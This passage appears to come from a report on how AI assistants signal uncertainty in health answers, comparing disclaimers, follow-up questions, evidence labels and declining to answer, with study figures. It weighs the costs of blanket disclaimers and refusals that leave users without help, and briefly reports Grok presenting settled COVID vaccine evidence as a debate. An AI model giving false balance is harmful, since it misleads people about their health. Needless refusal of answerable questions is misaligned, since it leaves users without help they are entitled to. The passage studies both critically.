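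A disclaimer on every answer can still help if it makes newcomers more careful in general. But people who see it every time have little reason to keep reading it, and in Liao and Sundar's experiment, trust stayed about the same when a sign about verification came without a working check.

The old disclaimers were more common when a medical image showed something serious (p = .023). GPT-4 Turbo added one to its answers for 34% of mammograms overall, but for 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Such a disclaimer gives some idea of what is at stake, but not of whether the answer is right. The pattern was less sensible for written questions, where disclaimers appeared on 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

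Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case. This is the stronger half of their proposal, and it would work best if the assistant omitted the disclaimer when little was at stake.

### Signals suited to health questions

Asking for missing symptoms has the strongest evidence from users. It made chatbots more accurate in the SymptomAI trial, though the trial did not show whether users then chose better care. The *JAMA Network Open* audit suggests the questions help because the models needed the extra facts. Cha reports that OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians, partly to make its models ask follow-up questions more often. However, a thorough interview may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, because people could take the questions as proof that the chatbot is careful.

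An assistant can also state what would change its advice. To the student with the severe headache, it might write, "If the pain reached its worst within a minute or so, call an ambulance now." The assistant needs to know which facts its answer depends on, but not whether the answer is wrong, and the user can supply a detail that neither had thought to mention. This seems the most promising signal for symptoms, but the user experiments on hedges, labels and sources didn't test it. The main risk is length. A list of ten conditions would make the important one easy to miss, and in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

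An assistant could usefully separate settled evidence from thin evidence when it discusses treatments. It could explain that doctors agree on paracetamol for a fever, while the case for soaking the feet rests on one study of 60 patients. In the closest test with users, Li and Aral highlighted doubtful text but didn't compare right answers with wrong ones. The method can also mislead users if the assistant misjudges the evidence. Tiller found that Grok gave "elements of false balance" on COVID vaccines, presenting a settled question as a debate.

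Declining to answer protects people only if they have a better source to turn to. If users looked up everything the assistant didn't fully answer on the same 100 AA-Omniscience questions, and their source was right 80% of the time, Argon's and Carbon's users would each have about 88 right answers and Opus's users about 79. If they had no other source, Opus's users would have the most right answers, along with 17 wrong ones.

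None of the experiments on hedges and confidence labels tested an assistant that declined to answer, so it's unclear whether people would look elsewhere, rephrase the question until they got an answer, or switch to a chatbot that guesses. In the restaurant study, people reacted badly when a grade was missing from a conversation, which suggests that some would resent an assistant that declined. In an emergency, a bare "I don't know" could be as harmful as a wrong answer. An assistant that can't tell a migraine from a hemorrhage can still tell the user to get emergency care without naming the cause.
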